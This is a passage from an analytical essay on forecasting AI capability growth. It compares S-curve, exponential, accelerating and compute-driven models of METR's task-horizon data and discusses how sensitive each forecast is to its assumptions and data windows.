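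The accuracy of the estimated ceiling therefore depends mostly on how much of the curve the data cover, which the forecaster doesn't know. Fifty data points did not remove the bias when they all came from the early stage. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb based on about 35,000 simulated fits. With 90 percent confidence, the error in the ceiling will be under 20 percent if each point is accurate to within 10 percent and the data cover at least half of the curve, by which point growth has visibly slowed.

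Wagenvoort also developed a correction that estimates the bias by simulation and removes it. When growth has reached 5 percent of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate is about right, and the middle half of estimates runs from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value. But the correction assumes that growth follows an S-curve, so it can't show that a ceiling exists. It also assumes that the forecaster knows what kind of noise the data contain.

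### An S-curve for task horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that levelling off fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth does. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its turning point, after which growth slows, was far in the future. The paper fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that set records on METR's earlier tasks and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, five months before the data ended.

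Ge and colleagues' S-curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because they chose it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Measuring errors in minutes also shortens the calibration window in practice. GPT-2's horizon was only a few seconds, so missing it by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total error, while missing GPT-5's by 10 percent adds far more. The eight models released in the fourteen months from September 2024 therefore largely determine the curve, even though the data begin in 2019.

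A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. A curve with their turning-point date, drawn through METR's values for o1 (about 40 minutes) and GPT-5 (about 2.3 hours on the earlier tasks), has a ceiling of roughly 3.7 hours. GPT-5's horizon is 55 percent longer on METR's current tasks, and the same adjustment raises the ceiling to 5.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the data, reached 5.3 hours on those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so that model alone doesn't quite rule out the ceiling, but the three results together make it very unlikely.

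#### Two technologies instead of one

Ge and colleagues say they did not intend a rigorous forecast. They propose a second model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that when several technologies follow S-curves and their effects multiply, growth starts out exponential, slows as each technology matures, and stops after the last one does. Exponential progress then continues only if researchers keep finding new technologies.

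The fitted turning points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The last clearly non-reasoning model in the data came out in October 2024, and the last model of any kind in November 2025. Both turning points therefore fall after the most direct data ends, and they depend heavily on the assumption that each technology follows an S-curve.

This model is harder to reject. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. The AI models released in early 2026 beat both forecasts, so they don't favour METR's curve over this one. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, about two months before the forecasts separate. *Position*, a later version of the paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, still claims that the single curve has passed its turning point, and calls for more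 rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

#### How long should a trend last?

Scott Alexander ridicules the single S-curve in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but says this needn't happen at the moment someone analyses it. His other examples are official forecasts that kept expecting solar power growth to stop and United Nations projections that kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten. He picked these because the forecasts failed, but his article also shows the airspeed record, which did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

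Alexander suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it has so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. He dates the start of the AI trend to 2019, which makes *a* equal to 7 and gives a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two years.

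The rule's result depends on the chosen start date, just as a fitted slope does. If the current trend began two years ago, with the acceleration of 2024, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that it will end within the next two years.

### The accelerating curve in *AI 2027*

If the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario erred, it erred in the other direction. Part of it extrapolated METR's 80 percent task horizon to the point where AI could do the work of a company's best programmers. Its two main forecasters each gave about a 40 percent chance to exponential growth and about 40 percent to faster-than-exponential growth.

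The accelerating curve started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time. The doubling times form a geometric series, so their sum is finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, a horizon of 15 minutes would grow to 256 hours in that time. The date is very sensitive to the assumed 10 percent. At 5 percent the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15 percent after 30.

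The data could not show which percentage was right, or whether doubling times would keep shrinking in this way. METR had eleven data points at the time. Two accelerating curves, each with three fitted parameters, match them almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters relied on other arguments, such as the suggestion that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Nobody had measured whether this was true for AI.

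After critics raised these problems, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, revised the model. The revision treated the 10 percent as uncertain and made his median date about two years later, 2030. It also assigned a higher probability, about 90 percent, to growth accelerating at some point. In many simulations, though, the acceleration began only later, and past data are even less useful for testing an acceleration that hasn't started.

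AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that task horizons were on pace with a central run of the model but behind a graph published with the scenario. The group now calls that graph erroneous, and Lifland had already agreed that it didn't represent the model.

One year of data that matches the forecast of accelerating growth is weak evidence for acceleration. After twelve months, the forecast with shrinking doubling times gives a time horizon only about 20 percent longer than a constant doubling time of 4.5 months does. That difference is well within METR's usual measurement error, which is a factor of two. After two years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of nearly four, which would be easier to detect if the test tasks were long enough to measure it.

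The horizon needed for full automation is uncertain too. AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, cut his median estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later post from the group, lists as weaknesses of the method that disagreement over how far the trend accelerates can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation.

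### Comparing shapes on later data

A forecaster can backtest curve shapes as well as windows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight shapes to early data on four measures of capability, starting with as few as four or five points. It scored each shape on the next six months of data, then added a point and repeated the test.

On three of the measures, including METR's horizons and the ECI, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration, but its data covered only about a year before reasoning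 models appeared.

The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but poor evidence about levelling off. None of the eight shapes was an S-curve. Only the two that allowed separate lines could have shown a slowdown, and only if it had already begun. A six-month test also can't distinguish curves that stay close together for a year or more.

### Forecasting the cause

Another option is to forecast what drives capability, then work out what that implies for the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this with computing power. The reasons to expect growth in computing power to slow, such as the longer lead times of larger projects, are independent of the task-horizon data.

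Their model has two equations. The task horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers use for experiments and how hard new ideas have become to find. If compute keeps growing at a constant rate, algorithms settle into growing at a constant rate proportional to it. When the horizon also grows at a constant rate, the result is

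growth of task horizon = c × growth of compute

So if compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves. Whitfill and colleagues estimated c from OpenAI's models and compute, then applied it to the company's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI will be able to do tasks that take a person a month with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown.

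#### What still depends on 2019–2025

The slowdown comes from outside the historical data, but much of the rest of the forecast does not:

| Part of the forecast | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Constant growth of task horizons | METR's data, 2019–2025 |
| Constant growth of compute, and the value of c | OpenAI's compute and horizons, 2018–2025 |
| Compute per dollar | Continues at its 2018–2025 rate |
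| Compute growth to 2030 | OpenAI's spending projections |
| Compute growth after 2030 | Continues at the projected 2029–2030 rate |
| Compute limits algorithmic progress | Assumption |

Both historical series are nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and any two such lines are proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Lafond and colleagues had the same difficulty with experience curves, where cumulative production grew so steadily that it added little information beyond a time trend. To estimate c well, a forecaster would need years in which compute growth changed a lot.

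Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it flattened somewhat at the top. The comparison supports the link with training compute, but it can't test how experiments improve algorithms. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven.

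They also used the model to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. The 95 percent interval, converted to yearly factors, is about 1.9 to 37.

The choice of window also affects the length of the delay. In spring 2026 the 80 percent horizon was about 1.5 hours, so it needed nearly seven more doublings to reach a month of work, about 167 hours. That would take until late 2029 at METR's rate since 2019, or until late 2028 at the rate since 2023. If compute growth slowed at the start of 2028, the faster path would have less than half as much growth left, so the delay would be less than half as long.

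The assumption that compute limits progress matters most if AI starts to do much of the research. The model rules out a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up algorithmic progress without more compute. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But that variant assumes the research workforce grows only 1.6-fold a year, the rate at which OpenAI's staff had grown.

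Growth since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with a fixed c. Growth in task horizons and the ECI sped up, while Epoch AI estimates that growth in new AI computing capacity slowed. Industry-wide capacity is a poor substitute for one company's research compute, and extra compute takes time to produce better models. Even so, the acceleration suggests that new training methods can change the relationship between compute and capability. A single value of c fitted to the whole period would not show such a change.
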